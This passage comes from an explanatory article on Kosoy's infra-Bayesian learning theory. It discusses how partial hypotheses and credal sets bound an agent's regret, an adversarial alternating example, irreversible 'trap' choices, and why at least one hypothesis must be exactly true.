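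If a hypothesis caps that probability at 0.9, the alternation soon breaks down by chance, and the agent presses the button at most about 20 times on average. If a hypothesis allows the adversary to produce a 1 every time, the adversary does more harm by doing so than by alternating, because the agent then loses 10 per round instead of 5 plus 1 for the button. The agent's regret per round therefore shrinks to zero under every hypothesis on its list, but in a world that really does alternate, the agent presses the button forever.

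This fault disappears if we add the hypothesis that every second observation is 0 and the others can be anything. The adversary's most harmful sequence is then the alternating one, so an agent that presses the button has a regret of 1 per round. A hypothesis that explains only some of the zeros also works, as long as the unexplained ones make up less than a tenth of the rounds. But the class of hypotheses must still account for most of the good things that happen to the agent, and nobody has shown how large the class would need to be in a realistic world.

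Irreversible mistakes are a separate problem. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pressing the left button on the first move brings the best possible reward forever and pressing the right button brings the worst. Under another hypothesis, the buttons are reversed. No policy has low regret under both, whether the hypotheses are complete or partial. This problem doesn't arise in the bandit results, because the options are the same in every round, or in the reinforcement learning results, because each episode starts afresh. Even the "trap" in the experiment is only a large loss, after which the agent can choose differently.

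Like Kosoy's forecasting theorem, the guarantees require at least one partial hypothesis to be exactly true. An agent can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but that hypothesis gives no useful guarantee. Kosoy hopes that the world has some regularities simple enough for an agent to compute and useful enough to exploit.

An agent can make a hypothesis more likely to be true by widening its credal set. If the second slot machine might sometimes pay with a probability slightly below 0.4, the agent can lower the limit to 0.35, but the guaranteed reward then also falls to 0.35. Appel and Kosoy use a similar method to cover infinite classes with finitely many hypotheses.
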